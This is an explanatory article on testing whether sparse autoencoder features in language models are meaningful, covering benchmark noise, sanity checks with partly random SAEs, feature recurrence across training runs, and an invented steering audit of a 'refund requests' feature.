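None of the tests adds a single feature's direction and records what the model writes, so a high score is at best indirect evidence that steering will work. The two tests that use probes don't run the rest of the model. They can show that a concept is missing from the reconstruction, but not how the output would change.

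Chanin advises against using those two tests. With 500 features ablated, the tests' scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the dictionaries worse. On synthetic data, a dictionary made from the true concepts scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on the test for spurious correlations. The targeted test averaged only 0.094 with 50 features, hardly more than the smallest reliable difference between scores.

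RAVEL's overall score was among the least noisy, but Chanin could not compare it with known concepts because it requires a real language model. Its "cause" component, which measures only whether the targeted fact changes, was much noisier, with a smallest reliable difference of 0.075. Chanin also trained four similar kinds of SAE from three random seeds each, and a different kind had the best cause score for each seed.

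### Can an SAE with random parts pass the same tests?

If a test shows that an SAE has learned the model's concepts, an SAE that could not have learned them should do much worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies this idea to SAEs with three kinds of restriction:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
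- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction can move, but has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The scores are averages over three seeds. Guessing would give 0.5 on the probing test.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing (RAVEL) |
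|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. The features of the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder had labels such as time expressions for future events and deadlines. The researchers conclude that passing these tests is not enough to show that a dictionary is meaningful.

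The editing result is weaker than it first appears. RAVEL averages two scores, one for changing the targeted fact and one for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is only slightly better than that, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is much better. In layer 19 of the same model and in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the small gaps there are weak evidence about either kind of SAE.

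The soft-frozen decoder matched full training, but its directions aren't entirely random. A direction of length one with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, which training can set freely. A stricter minimum cosine of 0.95 limits this component to 0.31, and the editing score was still 0.681. Small learned adjustments to random directions are evidently enough for a good score.

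RAVEL's editing method makes this less surprising. It trains a mask to select which features to swap, and in Hoang and colleagues' SAEs the mask for a city's country selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so thousands of directions can together produce almost any change, even if each is meaningless alone. The experiment is strong evidence that a RAVEL score can't validate single features. It didn't test steering with single features, so it doesn't show that a random feature steers as well as a trained one.

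Across both models, full training was still significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The researchers describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE also train the three restricted versions on the same data and report the gap on each test separately. Chanin cites the finding as complementary to the audit of *SAEBench*, which revealed a similar weakness. On synthetic data, nearly all trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on one probing test, though their directions' average similarity to the true concepts ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

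Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). The features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A label score can therefore reflect patterns in the text, since a random network still responds differently to different words. The *SAEBench* team repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with another scoring method, and the trained model scored slightly higher on labels and much higher on sparse probing.

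### Does the feature appear in another training run?

If a feature belongs to the model, an SAE trained from another random seed should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by matching the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

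By this measure, two SAEs with about 131,000 features for a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average run's features had no counterpart in the other runs. Wider dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did.

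A feature can have an accurate label even if it has no counterpart in the other SAE. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to fragments of words in other languages, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Researchers therefore can't use the label check to determine whether a feature will recur.

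Public SAEs may not be independent enough to test whether a feature recurs across dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all its SAEs started from the same random seed, so finding a feature again in another Gemma Scope SAE may be weaker confirmation than it seems.

SAEs can also behave alike without having the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With the smaller amounts, loss recovered and several other *SAEBench* scores were already close to the reference, while RAVEL scores rose and fell without a clear trend. The share of matching features, by Paulo and Belrose's definition, was much lower and rose steadily with more data:

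| SAE for Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

Interpreting these figures requires a comparison between two SAEs both trained on 500 million tokens. If such a pair shared only 40% of their features, 28.9% would be close to the highest overlap possible with any amount of data. The main point still holds, because the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference while sharing hardly any features with it.

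For editing, the more relevant question is whether matched features have the same effect. Li ablated a feature in one SAE and its match in another, and compared the two changes in the model's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. In three combinations of vision model, layer and width, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

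Li also derives the same error for the edited layer, before the rest of the model has processed the change:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The error is smallest when r equals cρ. This minimum is 1 − (cρ)², so the error can be 0.25 or less only if cρ is at least 0.87. In Paulo and Belrose's study, a direction cosine of 0.7 can be enough for two features to count as shared, but such a pair would have an error of at least 0.51 even if the features always fired together.

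This comparison at the edited layer wrongly predicted the result at the output for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting, compared with 3.4% for a rule based on the cosines of the encoder and decoder vectors. Researchers can use the comparison to exclude poor matches without running the later layers. However, the study covers only vision models, and each SAE was trained on about a million vectors or fewer. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that more data would increase the agreement.

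A feature that doesn't recur can still be useful for steering. Recurrence matters more when someone claims that the model itself uses the feature, or expects the edit to carry over after the SAE is replaced.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company wants its model to mention refunds more often, and a researcher finds a feature labelled "customers asking for refunds".

The dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 4% are dead, and an L0 of 90. The feature fires on 0.2% of tokens, so it is neither dead nor dense. On new texts, 94 of 100 passages that activate it are about refunds, including 45 of the 50 with the weakest activations. Only 2 of 100 inactive passages are about refunds, so a judge who predicted activation from the subject alone would be right on 96% of the 200 passages. The feature also fires on 83 of 100 newly written requests for refunds. Its closest neighbour,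 at a cosine of 0.41, is a feature for complaints, which seems harmless.

The researcher then adds the feature's direction while the model answers 100 everyday questions unrelated to refunds. The feature's natural maximum is 40. As a control, the researcher repeats the test with 20 random features of similar frequency and strength, at the same doses.

| Dose | Answers that mention refunds | Range for controls | Answers that apologise | Range for controls | Fluent answers |
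|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | – | 6 | – | 98 |
| 10 | 2 | 0–4 | 11 | 3–9 | 97 |
| 20 | 4 | 0–6 | 24 | 3–10 | 95 |
| 40 | 7 | 1–9 | 38 | 2–11 | 90 |
| 80 | 6 | 0–8 | 35 | 1–9 | 41 |

At a dose of 40, seven answers mention refunds, up from two without the edit. But the feature fails the effect check because three of the 20 controls do at least as well, which means a random feature would have about a 4/21 (19%) chance of matching this result. A prompt that asks the model to mention refunds succeeds on 88 of the 100 questions, so the questions and the counting method don't explain the failure.

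The side effects at this dose are mild. Accuracy on unrelated questions falls from 80% to 77%, which is above the 76% minimum the researcher had set in advance. The edit also has a clear effect, but the effect is to make the model apologise. Companies often apologise when replying to refund requests, so a feature that detects these requests could well help the model predict the reply.

The researcher noticed the apologies only after seeing the answers, so this effect needs a separate test. On 100 new questions with 99 new controls, 36 answers contain an apology at a dose of 40, and no control produces more than 12. A random feature would have about a 1% chance of outscoring all 99 controls. The company could use the feature to make its model more apologetic, but it will need another way to make the model bring up refunds.
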